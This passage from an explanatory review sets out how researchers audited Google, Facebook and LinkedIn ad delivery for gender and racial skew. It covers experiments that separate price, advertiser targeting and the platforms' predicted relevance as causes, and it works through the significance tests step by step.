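Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on Reuters.com less than once in 1,000 tries, and a gap as large as the one on Google.com less than once in 100. Some individual names showed the opposite pattern. On Reuters.com, 81% of the ads for Dustin, a white-identifying name, used arrest wording.

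These percentages cover only the ads that appeared. Of the 835 Black-identifying names Sweeney searched on Google.com, about 40% brought up an ad suggesting an arrest, compared with about 4% of the 1,349 white-identifying names. This gap is much wider but harder to interpret, because it depends on which names the company bid on as well as on the ads' wording, and because the people with white-identifying names tended to have a larger online presence.

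The wording could differ because Google let an advertiser supply several versions of an ad for the same search. At first the software showed each version equally often, and over time it favoured whichever got the most clicks. Sweeney left four explanations open:

- Instant Checkmate supplied the arrest wording mainly for Black-identifying names.
- It supplied the same wordings for everyone, but people clicked on the arrest version more often when the name was Black-identifying.
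- Google stores ads in a cache to deliver them quickly, and this favoured versions that were already there.
- Some of these causes worked together.

Under the first explanation, the disparity would exist even if the software picked among the supplied versions at random. Under the second, it comes from the software maximising clicks.

The company's founders told Sweeney that they had assigned ad wordings to groups of last names, not first names. That would suggest the disparity came from the public's clicks, though last names also correlate with race in the US. An auditor could test the founders' account by searching for many pairs of names that share a last name, such as Latanya Smith and Jill Smith. If the account was true, both searches in a pair would have started with the same wordings, and a consistent difference between them would have to come from Google's side.

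Lambrecht and Tucker (2020), in *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning*, returned to Sweeney's setting and proposed another possible cause, that software learns more slowly about groups for which it has less data. Suppose everyone dislikes the arrest wording, whatever the name. At a click rate of 1%, a name that people search 10,000 times a month produces about 100 clicks, and a name that people search 100 times produces about one. The software would soon drop the arrest wording for the common name but keep showing it half the time for the rare one. If Black-identifying names are rarer, searches for them would show more arrest ads even though nobody preferred those ads.

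On the five-level scale, Sweeney established that a disparity exists but not that Google's delivery caused it, because the advertiser may have specified the difference in its instructions.

### Browsers with a randomly assigned gender

Sweeney searched for real people's names, which differ in more than race. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) avoided this problem in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* by simulating users. Their tool, AdFisher, opens copies of Firefox with no history or cookies, uses them to visit websites, and records the ads Google shows.

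In the main gender experiment, AdFisher used 1,000 browsers and randomly set half to male and half to female on Google's Ad Settings page, where people could view and edit what Google had inferred about them. Every browser then visited the same 100 employment websites and collected ads from the *Times of India* site. AdFisher ran ten browsers at a time and compared only browsers from the same batch, because the supply of ads changes from hour to hour.

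The researchers trained a program to guess a browser's gender setting from the ads it received, without deciding in advance which ads to look for. They trained it on 900 of the browsers and tested it on the remaining 100, where it was right 93% of the time, against 50% for guessing at random. To check that this wasn't luck, they shuffled the gender labels within each batch a million times and found that the shuffled labels almost never matched the ads as well as the real ones did. The two ads most indicative of a browser set to male came from a career coaching service and promoted executive jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

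Real men and women differ in age, occupation, browsing habits and much else, and any of these might explain why they see different ads. The experiment set each simulated browser's gender at random, so only chance could make the two groups differ in anything else. The gender setting must therefore have caused the difference in ads.

But AdFisher randomised the gender setting before anyone else in the chain had acted. The coaching service could have used the setting to target men, a rival advertiser could have used it to bid more for women, or Google's software could have used it to predict that women were less likely to click. In all three cases, switching a browser from male to female would change its ads. The experiment therefore shows that the gender setting affected the ads, but not who or what used it. AdFisher established part of the third-level claim, that a given signal carries the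 disparity, but not the second-level claim, that the platform's delivery produced it.

Four of the researchers' five gender experiments found no significant difference. One of these did not include visits to the employment sites, and the other three took place two months later, when the coaching ads had almost vanished. A repeat of the original set-up recorded only 48 showings, which all went to male browsers but were too few to be conclusive. The original result is still very unlikely to be a fluke, since it remains highly significant after correcting for the five experiments. But it depends mostly on one advertiser's campaign in one month, and Datta and colleagues do not claim that it generalises to ordinary users.

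Three of the researchers and two colleagues at Berkeley later examined the possible causes in *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018).

| Possible source | How male browsers could have got more of the ads | What the companies told a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Google alone | It programmed the system to show the ad less often to women | |
| The advertiser | It targeted men, or chose traits that are more common among men | It denied targeting by gender and said it wanted highly paid people over 45 with executive experience |
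| Rival advertisers | They bid more to reach women | Google suggested this |
| Other users | Men had clicked on this ad more, or women had clicked more on other ads | |

Several of these could also have combined, and the 2018 paper does not exclude a programming error or interference by hackers.

The advertiser's account is puzzling because the simulated browsers had no age, salary or career. If Google treated some of them as likely executives, it must have inferred this from the gender setting, using patterns it had found among real people. In that case, the advertiser could have asked only for executives, and Google could have shown the ad mostly to men. To test what an advertiser could do on purpose, the researchers placed a housing ad and targeted it at interests that are more common among men. The ad appeared over 23,000 times, and 75% of those appearances were to men. Deliberate targeting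 is therefore a realistic possibility, but this test is not evidence that the coaching service did it.

Another AdFisher experiment shows how easily an auditor could name the wrong cause. Browsers that had visited 100 websites about substance abuse later saw ads for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times, while a control group that had visited no websites beforehand never saw them. The centre's own site was among the 100, and advertisers often pay to show ads to people who have visited their site. The researchers suspected that this was the reason but couldn't confirm it, though leaving the centre's site off the list would have been a simple test. An auditor who overlooked this possibility could easily have concluded that Google had classified the users as addicts.

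### A neutral ad that reached more men

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, worked with the advertiser, a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM), which let them rule out its targeting as the cause. They ran the same Facebook ad, with the text "Information about STEM careers", in 191 countries and aimed it at everyone over 18. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women, a difference of 28%.

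| Age | Times shown to men | Times shown to women | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 0.16% | 0.21% |

In every age group, the women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than the men did. But an auditor who knew only how often men and women saw the ad would probably guess that Facebook had learned that men are more interested in STEM careers.

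Lambrecht and Tucker checked several other explanations. A shortage of women on Facebook is an unlikely one, since women made up 54% of its US users and were more active than men. The ratio of women to men reached was also not significantly related to a country's wealth or to World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality, although much of the World Bank data was missing. Another possibility is that Facebook was trying to get equal numbers of clicks from each group, which would mean showing the ad less to groups that click more. The totals for men and women fit this closely, at 3,570 and 3,507 clicks, but clicks varied widely between age groups, and they found no sign of balancing there.

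Their explanation is that women cost more to reach. Average click rates across the campaigns were 0.131% for men and 0.167% for women. If Facebook's predictions matched those rates, the initial maximum bid of 20 cents per click would make the STEM ad worth about 26 cents per thousand showings to men and 33 cents per thousand to women, leaving ad quality aside. If rival ads were worth 25 cents per thousand for men and 35 cents for women, the STEM ad would win the auctions for men but lose those for women, despite women's higher click rate.

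The prices the advertiser paid do not reliably show whether women cost more to reach, because it had set the same maximum bid for men and women. Any woman who cost more than that was shown another advertiser's ad and was left out of the average. The recorded prices averaged 12.086 cents per click for men and 12.087 cents for women. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore collected the bids that Facebook recommended for reaching each group in each country. These were about 5 cents higher for women, on an overall average of 45 cents, and the premium was largest for women aged 25 to 44. Data from a separate retailer suggested why advertisers might pay more to reach women. Among people who clicked on its ads for household and fashion goods, women were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart.

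Lambrecht and Tucker write that the click rates rule out the possibility that the algorithm learned women were less likely to click. This is a little too strong because of infra-marginality. If women cost more to reach, Facebook may have shown the ad only to the women most likely to click, and they could click more than the men even if women in general were less interested. Lambrecht and Tucker also showed the ad to 152 Americans in a survey whose participants Facebook did not choose. Men and women said they were about equally likely to click on it. Stated intentions are weak evidence about behaviour, but these do not support the idea that the ad appealed mainly to men.

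The price explanation is, in Lambrecht and Tucker's words, "suggestive rather than conclusive", since they could not see rivals' bids or Facebook's predictions. Still, it is the clearest reason not to treat a skewed audience as evidence of who engages with an ad. It also does not identify the objective, since software could avoid women because they cost more to reach, whether it was maximising clicks, views or Facebook's revenue.

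Smaller US tests on three other platforms also reached more men than women, but the reasons may differ. On Google's display network, men saw 38,000 ads and women saw 26,817, though women again had the higher click rate. On Instagram, men saw 9,595 ads and women saw 1,560. Men's click rate was about twice women's, and a click cost $0.95 for men and $1.74 for women. Higher engagement and lower prices for men could each explain the Instagram gap, so an auditor couldn't tell which was responsible.

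### Competition, timing and budget

None of these auditors could hold competition from other advertisers constant. Sweeney and the AdFisher team studied other companies' ads, whose bids and instructions they never saw. Lambrecht and Tucker ran their own ad but could not directly measure how much it cost to reach men and women. They tried to run a separate campaign for each gender, but Facebook rejected the campaigns because it did not allow employment ads to exclude either gender. Facebook has since changed how it reports recommended bids, so other researchers can't easily repeat the part of the study that used them.

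AdFisher controlled timing best, through its simultaneous batches. Sweeney searched at different hours and on different days over a month. Lambrecht and Tucker paused a country's campaign at the end of the day on which it passed 5,000 viewers, and after a week they raised the bid in 29 countries where it had not reached that number. Their campaigns therefore differed in length, spending and sometimes price. These differences alone could affect the share of men among viewers, for instance if the cheapest people to reach are mostly men and a short campaign ends before reaching anyone else.

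Lambrecht and Tucker could have solved much of this problem by running an ad for nursing careers alongside the STEM one, with the same bid and budget. Both ads would then have competed with the same advertisers for the same women. The higher price of reaching women would have pushed both audiences towards men, so it could not by itself have explained why one audience was more male than the other. Later experiments on Facebook used paired ads like these to separate the effect of price from that of predicted relevance.

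## Facebook experiments that separated price from predicted relevance

Fewer women than men saw Lambrecht and Tucker's STEM ad, perhaps because women cost more to reach or because Facebook predicted that the ad was less relevant to them. In 2019 Ali and colleagues separated these two causes by changing an ad's budget and then its content, each time holding the other constant. Outsiders had little evidence on the question at the time. When the US housing department sued Facebook that year, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that ad delivery played a role in discrimination.

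### Holding the auction steady

Ali and colleagues ran all the ads in each experiment at the same time. Most ads had a budget of $20 a day and ran for about six hours. Unless noted otherwise, they used the "Traffic" objective, which advertisers choose to ask Facebook for clicks on a link. The researchers counted people rather than impressions, so a person who saw an ad five times counted once.

Ads from the same experiment can also compete with each other. To control for this, the researchers generated 20 lists of a million random phone numbers and uploaded them to Facebook as Custom Audiences, which let an advertiser specify exactly who may see an ad. Facebook matched about 220,000 users on each list, and ads that used different lists could not compete for the same person. The researchers repeated some experiments with all adult US users as the audience and found equivalent skews, so competition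 among their own ads was not the main cause.

With these controls, two ads face the same rival advertisers, but the rivals can still affect the size of the gap between the ads' audiences. Suppose an ad for lumber jobs is worth 3 cents in an auction to reach a man and 1 cent in an auction to reach a woman, and these values are reversed for an ad for nursing jobs. If rivals bid 2 cents for everyone, the lumber ad reaches only men and the nursing ad only women. If rivals bid half a cent, both ads can reach everyone. The gap in the first case exists only because Facebook values the two ads differently for men and women.

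### Inferring race from location

Facebook does not report viewers' race, but it does report which media market they are in. North Carolina publishes voter records that include each voter's name, address and self-reported race. Ali and colleagues divided the state's largest media markets into two sets, then built audiences in which everyone from one set was white and everyone from the other was Black.

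| Audience | Voters from Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham | Voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and the two Greenville markets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 white | 400,000 Black |
| B | 400,000 Black | 400,000 white |
| C | 900,002 white | 892,097 Black |

If an ad aimed at audience A reaches 300 people in the Raleigh group of markets and 700 in the Charlotte group, the researchers estimate that 30% of its viewers were white. About 10% of delivery went to people outside all these markets, who may have been travelling or have moved. The researchers could not infer the race of these people.

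With this method, a difference between regions can look like a difference between races. If people in Charlotte are more interested in luxury flats, an ad for luxury flats aimed only at audience A will seem to favour Black users. Running the same ad to audience B reverses the error, so adding the two results largely cancels it. Ali and colleagues did this for their housing ads but ran their job ads only to audience C, so the racial figures for the job ads could include some regional differences.

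*Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues, 2022) improved the method by using two whole states, Florida and North Carolina, and running every ad twice, the second time with the races reversed. Less than 1% of ad delivery fell outside the two states.

Ali and colleagues compare ads that ran together because even a neutral ad, targeted at a list with equal numbers of Black and white voters, may reach more of one group than the other.

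### One ad with six budgets

The first experiment tested whether prices could skew delivery independently of an ad's content. Ali and colleagues ran several copies of the same ad at each of six daily budgets: $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ads targeted all US users and −0.73 when they targeted the phone-number lists.

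Because the ad never changed, its picture and text cannot explain the shift. Facebook probably spends a small budget on the people who are cheapest to reach, who are more often men, and reaches more women as the budget grows. This explanation fits Lambrecht and Tucker's account of the STEM ad. But like Lambrecht and Tucker, Ali and colleagues did not see rivals' bids, and a larger budget may also change how Facebook spreads its bids over the day. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that budgets affect the share of men than of why they do.

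The shift was also only about ten percentage points, far too small to explain audiences like Global Witness's, which was 96% male. In later experiments, the researchers gave all the ads they compared the same budget.

### Taking an ad apart

Next the researchers made one ad about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics. They first ran both with no text, no headline and a blank picture, so the ads differed only in their links, to bodybuilding.com and elle.com. Men made up 48% of the bodybuilding ad's audience and 40% of the cosmetics ad's. Adding the text and headline changed little. When the researchers added the pictures, the bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% women.

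This difference must have arisen because Facebook treated the two ads differently based on their content, mostly their pictures. Rivals' prices and the advertiser's targeting can't explain it, since both ads ran at the same time with the same budget and neither specified a gender.

The text still had some influence when the ad included a picture. When the researchers swapped the pictures, the ad with a bodybuilding picture and cosmetics text came closest to an even split between men and women. The ad with a cosmetics picture and bodybuilding text still went mainly to women.

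An ad's picture can affect delivery in two ways. Facebook's software might analyze the picture and predict who will respond, or it might first show the ad to a mixed group and learn from their clicks. The skew appeared from the beginning of delivery, which suggests that Facebook did not need to wait for clicks.

To test this further, Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures on two ads that had been running for six hours and 32 minutes. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women shown each ad had reversed. The researchers found no significant change in how often men or women clicked. If the software had relied only on the record of clicks from the previous six hours, it should have kept showing each ad to its old audience for a while. But editing an ad might reset that record, and a busy ad can collect new clicks within minutes, so this test makes learning from clicks unlikely but does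 not rule it out.

### Pictures and links that only software could read

Ali and colleagues then changed the picture without changing what people saw. They took ten pictures, five that would stereotypically interest men and five women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. On Facebook's white background, each copy looked like a blank square, but the file still contained the image data. The copies couldn't be fully transparent, because Facebook would have recognised them as duplicates and refused them.

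The researchers ran the ten visible pictures, the ten transparent ones and five truly blank ones together, all with the same text and link. When all US users were eligible, the masculine pictures reached an audience that was about 58% men, and the feminine ones about 44%. With the phone-number lists, the shares of men were 43% and 39%. In both cases the transparent pictures had about the same effect as the visible ones. Viewers could not have reacted differently to squares that looked the same, so Facebook's software must have analyzed the pictures.

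The researchers checked whether chance could produce such gaps with a test for the difference between two proportions:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and p is the share of men in both audiences combined. Suppose each group of ads reached 1,000 people, with shares of 58% and 44%. Then p is 0.51, and

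Z = 0.14 / √(0.51 × 0.49 × 0.002) = 0.14 / 0.0224 ≈ 6.3

Ali and colleagues required a Z of at least 2.576, which chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, the gap between 43% and 39% would give a Z of only 1.8. Reaching 2.576 would take about 2,000 people in each group. The actual Z for the transparent pictures shown to all US users was over 10.

This test counts every viewer as a separate observation, which is reasonable for deciding whether these ten pictures led to different audiences. But Facebook may analyze each picture once and apply the result to thousands of people, so for a claim about masculine and feminine pictures in general, the sample is closer to five pictures of each kind.

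The same research group (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) used a similar trick on political ads in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*. They ran three copies of an ad that showed an American flag and asked people to register to vote. Each copy linked to a different page on the researchers' own website. When Facebook's software checked the links, the site returned Donald Trump's campaign page for one copy, Bernie Sanders's for another, and general voting information for the third. People who clicked any of the copies went to the same official page about voting. Facebook still showed the "Sanders" copy more to users it had labelled liberal and the "Trump" copy more to users it had labelled conservative. Facebook's software therefore uses linked pages as well as pictures to decide who sees an ad.

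On the five-level scale, these experiments establish that the system causes a skew and that it does so through the content of pictures and links. They do not show how the software represents a picture. It might label the picture "bodybuilding", or compare it with earlier pictures without any label a person would recognise.

### When relevance changes the price

The political ads also showed that price and predicted relevance are hard to separate. Ali and colleagues ran ads for Sanders and Trump at the same time, targeting the same conservative users. On the first day, the Sanders ad reached 4,772 of them at $15.39 per thousand impressions, while the Trump ad reached 7,588 at $10.98. The pattern reversed for liberal users. A neutral ad cost about the same for both groups ($12.07 for liberals and $12.65 for conservatives).

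Rival advertisers can't account for these differences, because the Sanders and Trump ads faced the same rivals. Facebook explains in its documentation that "we subsidize relevant ads in auctions", so the extra cost partly reflects Facebook's own prediction of how relevant an ad is.

This complicates the price explanation for the STEM ad. Women may cost more to reach because rivals bid more for them, or because Facebook treats that particular ad as less relevant to them. A second ad aimed at the same people, such as one for nursing careers, would help distinguish these explanations.

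In the political experiments, among registered voters in North Carolina, Democrats made up about 69% of the audience for the Sanders ad, 47% for the neutral ad and 39% for the Trump ad. Surprisingly, among people who had donated to the two campaigns, the share of Democrats did not differ significantly between the three ads. The researchers suggest that Facebook may have had too little information about the donors to predict their politics, but they did not test this. An auditor who had studied only donors could have wrongly concluded that political content does not affect Facebook's ad delivery.

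### Ads for jobs and housing

The bodybuilding and cosmetics ads were useful for finding a mechanism, but few people would be harmed by missing them. Ali and colleagues therefore made ads for eleven kinds of job, each linking to real vacancies. The ad for each job had five versions, which pictured a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no people. All of them ran for 24 hours to audience C.

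The lumber ads reached over 90% men and over 70% white users, the supermarket cashier ads 85% women, and the taxi ads an estimated 75% Black audience. Ads for janitors reached over 65% women and over 75% Black users. Comparing eleven jobs in pairs takes 55 tests, and some will look significant by chance, so the researchers divided their 1% significance threshold by 55. Most of the differences remained significant.

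The housing ads offered cheap and luxury properties to rent and to buy, and each ad ran to audiences A and B. White users made up 27% of those who saw the luxury rental ads and 49% of those who saw the ads for cheap houses to buy. A generic ad that linked to Google, run at the same time, reached a similar audience to the luxury rental ads, so the 27% is weak evidence that Facebook steered luxury rentals towards Black users. The ads for cheap houses to buy differed more clearly from the generic ad, with white users making up a much larger share of their audience.

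The job and housing ads differed in text, picture and link, so the results do not show which of these caused the skew. The ads also ran long enough for clicks to influence delivery. But the results do show that skew is not limited to ads for hobbies and cosmetics.

Kaplan and colleagues later isolated the effect of the person in the picture. They used software to create artificial faces, varying the apparent race, gender and age while keeping most of the picture the same. In a test with an ad for a career guide, the audience was on average 81% Black when the ad showed a Black adult's face and 50% Black when it showed a white adult's. They then placed faces on ads for the same eleven kinds of job. The audience for a lumber job ad was 55% Black with a Black man's face and 28% Black with a white man's. The apparent gender of the face had no significant effect on the share of women who saw the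 job ads.

Reversing the races between states also reduces the worry that regional differences affected the 2019 job results. Even with this reversal, ads for different jobs still reached audiences with clearly different racial mixes.

### Evidence for engagement as the objective

It is tempting to conclude from all this that Facebook's system maximises engagement, meaning responses such as clicks and comments. The claim is plausible, but most of the support comes from Facebook's own documentation. The pages that Ali and colleagues quote say that Facebook shows an ad to people who are "likely to get you that optimization event", such as a click. They also say that it calculates relevance from the positive and negative feedback it expects. Without those pages, the skew would fit a model with any of these training targets:

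- clicks, if men click more often on bodybuilding pictures;
- time spent looking at the ad, even if nobody clicks;
- the chance that a person hides the ad, which the system would try to keep low;
- purchases, if men buy more bodybuilding products;
- the audiences that earlier advertisers chose for similar pictures.

A model that learned to copy past advertisers' targeting would not need to predict viewers' behaviour at all. If past advertisers aimed bodybuilding ads at men, the model would direct a new one to men too, even if its advertiser had targeted everyone. It would also respond to transparent pictures, show a skew from the first minutes and change that skew soon after a swap. None of the 2019 experiments distinguishes such a model from one that predicts clicks.

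To tell the candidate objectives apart, an auditor would need pictures for which they predict different audiences. For example, men might look at a picture longer while women click on it more. Facebook does not tell advertisers how long people look at an ad, so the auditor would have to measure that elsewhere, perhaps by paying volunteers to scroll through a copy of the app.

The experiments count against some simple hypotheses, including that Facebook only matches viewers to pictures of people like themselves. This hypothesis fits the results for race well, but it does not explain two findings by Kaplan and colleagues. Stock photos of teenage girls went mostly to men, who made up 56.6% of the audience, and photos of children went mostly to women.

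The experiments also suggest that the system optimizes for more than the objective the advertiser selects. The transparent-image ads used the "Reach" objective, which asks Facebook to show an ad to as many people as possible. (Under "Traffic", Facebook adjusted the contrast and made the hidden pictures visible.) If only the number of people had mattered, the data in an invisible picture should not have affected who saw the ad, but it did. The political ads with disguised links also used "Reach", and Facebook skewed their delivery too.

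The quality score in the auction could explain this. In documentation that Ali and colleagues quote, Facebook described "ad quality and relevance" as a measure of how interesting or useful a given user would find an ad. Such a score could steer an ad towards men even when the advertiser had not asked for clicks. If so, the auction maximises a total that includes something besides the advertiser's goal, as the published formula implies.

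### Click rates among chosen viewers

In the picture-swapping experiment, Ali and colleagues used click rates as evidence that viewers' behaviour had not caused the change in delivery. But, as with the STEM ad, those rates cover only the people Facebook selected to see the ad, and different women may have seen the bodybuilding ad after the swap. Similar click rates before and after therefore do not show that women in general would have responded the same way to both versions.

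*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains how A-B tests of ads on Facebook can mislead. These tests compare people's responses to two ads. Facebook randomly assigns each user to be eligible for one ad, but its software then chooses which eligible users see it. The two ads therefore reach different mixes of people, a pattern called divergent delivery. This is the same as delivery skew, but marketing researchers worry about it because differences in response may come from the audiences rather than the ads.

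In one of their invented examples, the users are either Poets or Quants, and the advertiser can't tell which is which. One ad features words and the other numbers. The table gives the response to each ad, in points.

| | Response among Poets | Response among Quants | Quants among those who see it | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ad | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers ad | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

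The words ad works better for both groups, but the numbers ad has the higher average because Facebook shows it mostly to Quants, who respond strongly to either ad. The advertiser sees only the averages, so picks the worse ad. Breaking the results down by gender and age does not solve this, because the software selects people by many characteristics it doesn't report.

An auditor therefore cannot tell from click data whether Facebook's predictions are accurate. Suppose the few men who see a cosmetics ad rarely click on it. Other men might be equally uninterested, or Facebook might have shown the ad to men who were less interested than others. To find out, an auditor would have to show the ad to a random sample of users, which advertisers cannot arrange. Ali and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliver some ads this way to avoid discrimination. Doing so would also produce the missing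 data.

The objection does not affect the main causal finding, which depends on who saw the ads rather than on what they did next. The comparison between transparent pictures uses no click rates. Divergent delivery in an A-B test also supports the finding, since it means ads with the same settings reach different people.

### Were the ads too stereotyped?

Ali and colleagues picked ads for their contrast, such as bodybuilding versus cosmetics and, only slightly less extreme, lumber versus supermarket jobs. The large gaps in delivery between these ads show that the system can produce such disparities, but not how large they are for typical ads.

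Braun and Schwartz found much smaller gaps when they tested real recruitment ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook in 2018. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for ads about working in a domestic violence unit, 49.7% for ads about data analysis and 47.4% for ads about patrol work. These differences were statistically significant, but even the largest, about five points, would be hard to notice without a careful test.

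Real advertisers also use stereotyped pictures. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) examined real job ads and found advertisers running many campaigns whose pictures showed people of only one apparent gender. If delivery software reacts to the people in a picture, it can amplify the advertiser's choice.

The broadest evidence comes from *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 181,890 A-B tests that advertisers ran in 2025. Four of the five authors work for Meta, one of them part-time, and they had data that no outside auditor could get. For each test, they compared the two audiences on demographics, activity and 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to summarise a user. They counted a difference as meaningful if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. For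 gender, that would be roughly the difference between an audience that is 55% men and one that is 45% men. About 22% of the differences were that large.

Many of those tests compared ads with different audiences or budgets, so content did not cause all of the differences. Burtch and colleagues then kept only the 46,912 tests in which both ads had the same optimisation goal, audience, budget and bid settings. In tests that aimed for conversions, such as sales, 14.4% of the differences exceeded the threshold, compared with 5.1% in tests that aimed for awareness. Divergent delivery is therefore common among ordinary ads, but gaps as large as the one between lumber and cashier jobs are probably unusual.

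The contrast between goals is also evidence about the objective. If the software looks for likely buyers when an advertiser wants sales, and for as many people as possible when an advertiser wants awareness, differences in content should matter more in the first case. In conversion tests, 32% of differences were statistically significant, against 18% in awareness tests. Sample size does not easily explain this contrast, because conversion tests were about a fifth as large on average, which makes real differences harder to detect. A more serious problem is that advertisers chose the goals themselves, and those who want sales may test pictures that differ more. Running the same pairs of ads under both goals would remove this problem.

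Burtch and colleagues also found no sign of divergent delivery in 20 awareness tests with especially strict settings, including a single still picture per ad and about one viewing per person. A five-ad test that one of them had run only in Facebook's news feed showed none either. These results seem to conflict with the 2019 experiments, in which "Reach" ads with invisible pictures or disguised links still produced a skew. Meta may have changed its system in the intervening years, or the advertisers' pictures may have been too alike to produce a noticeable gap. Repeating the invisible-picture experiment under the strict settings would help decide between these explanations.

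## Job and education ad experiments that ruled out qualifications

Ali and colleagues' lumber ads reached mostly men and their cashier ads mostly women, but Facebook could have answered that the two jobs require different qualifications. If more men than women have worked in forestry, software that selects for qualifications will show lumber jobs mostly to men. US employment law lets employers select people by genuine job requirements, so this could also be a legal defence. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this explanation by advertising pairs of jobs with similar requirements.

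### Similar jobs with different workforces

Within each pair, the two employers or their industries had very different shares of women.

| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, pizza (2% women) | Instacart, groceries (over 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (14% to 19%) | Netflix (35%) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% across car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewellery stores) |

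The Domino's figure comes from a British pay report, but the driving jobs were in North Carolina. For Nvidia, 19% is the share of women among all employees, and 14% is an outside estimate of their share among technical staff.

The ads linked to real vacancies and showed a company logo or an office, so that the picture would not favour men or women. The researchers ran the two ads in each pair at the same time and to the same people, with a budget of $50 per ad. They used three audiences on Facebook and three on LinkedIn, for a total of 18 comparisons. They chose the "conversion" objective, which tells the platform to find people likely to act on the ad, for example by applying.

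If a platform only looked for qualified people, both ads in a pair should reach the same mix of men and women. If it reproduced the gender makeup of the existing workforces, the Instacart, Netflix and Reeds ads should reach relatively more women than the ads they were paired with.

The delivery-driver ads are the best test because the two jobs' qualifications match most closely. In MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs*, Piotr Sapieżyński, who worked on the 2019 Facebook experiments, accepted that someone could argue that selling cars and selling jewellery need different qualifications, but he thought the difference between delivering pizza and delivering groceries was negligible. The software jobs could also differ, since a vacancy at Nvidia may require skills that one at Netflix does not.

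### Why it doesn't matter who was online

More women than men may have been online when the ads ran, and nobody outside the platform knows the proportion. If o is the share of women among the qualified people online, then without skew, women's share of the first ad's audience, s₁, and of the second ad's audience, s₂, should both equal o. The auditor can't measure o but can check whether s₁ = s₂. If women make up 47% of the Domino's ad's audience and 57% of the Instacart ad's, the platform has treated the two ads differently, whatever the value of o.

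The same reasoning covers qualifications. The researchers only needed the same people to be qualified for both jobs. Men and women could differ in their qualifications, and most of the audience could be unqualified.

To test whether chance could explain a gap, they used the same Z statistic as Ali and colleagues but with a lower threshold of 1.96. If only chance were at work, Z would fall above 1.96 or below -1.96 just 5% of the time.

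LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so the researchers adapted the method that Ali and colleagues had used for race. Each audience combined men from one half of North Carolina's counties with women from the other half, and some audiences reversed the halves.

In one LinkedIn run, women accounted for 233 of the 474 Domino's impressions with a known gender (49.2%) and 232 of the 426 Instacart ones (54.5%). The combined share is 51.7%, so

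Z = 0.053 / √[0.517 × 0.483 × (1/426 + 1/474)] = 0.053 / 0.0334 ≈ 1.6

The gap is in the expected direction but is not large enough to rule out chance.

### Facebook's skew and LinkedIn's near absence of it

On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew that matched the existing workforces. For the sales jobs, Z was 11 or more. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine was significant.

That exception was one of the sales runs, with a Z only slightly above the threshold, and the paper's description of it is contradictory. It calls the skew the opposite of what the researchers expected, but then reports that more women saw the Reeds ad, which is what they expected. The published counts for a different audience show the Reeds ad reaching a smaller share of women (46%) than the Leith ad (52%), with a Z of about 1.6. These counts make it slightly more likely that the exception also ran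 against the workforce pattern, but they don't settle it. Nine independent tests at this threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 37% of the time, so a single weak exception means little.

LinkedIn's samples were also small. With about 450 impressions of known gender for each driver ad, only a gap of about 6.5 percentage points or more would be significant, so the five-point gap between Domino's and Instacart may be real even though it wasn't significant. A skew as large as Facebook's would probably have shown up, though. If each Facebook sales ad had 4,000 impressions, a Z of 11 would mean a gap of about 12 points, which would usually be significant even in LinkedIn's smaller samples. So LinkedIn's skew is probably smaller than Facebook's, but it may not be zero.

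### The same ads with a different goal

The researchers then reran the three pairs on Facebook, changing the advertiser's objective from conversion to "reach" (as many viewers as possible). This is the most informative step for inferring what Facebook optimises, because it changes part of the optimiser but not the ads.

The gap between the ads shrank for all three kinds of job, but it was still significant in seven of the nine runs.

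Meta's auction formula suggests why both things could happen. Suppose the bid for the Instacart ad is $1 per application, and Facebook predicts that 3% of women and 2% of men will apply. The ad is then worth a cent more when the viewer is a woman. If the Domino's ad has the opposite predictions, the two ads will reach different audiences. With the reach objective, the advertiser pays for people to see the ad, so the predicted chance of applying should not be in the formula. The quality score is the remaining term that could favour women for one ad and men for the other.

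Ali and colleagues' experiment with invisible pictures suggested that the ranking uses something besides the goal the advertiser requests, and the skew that remained under the reach setting supports this. The ranking could be using the quality score, but Facebook could also have filtered ads by predicted interest before the auction, or used click predictions under the reach setting without documenting it. This experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

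The 2021 audit also directly compares two goals, using the same pairs of ads for both. This avoids the main weakness of Burtch and colleagues' later comparison, in which advertisers chose their own goals.

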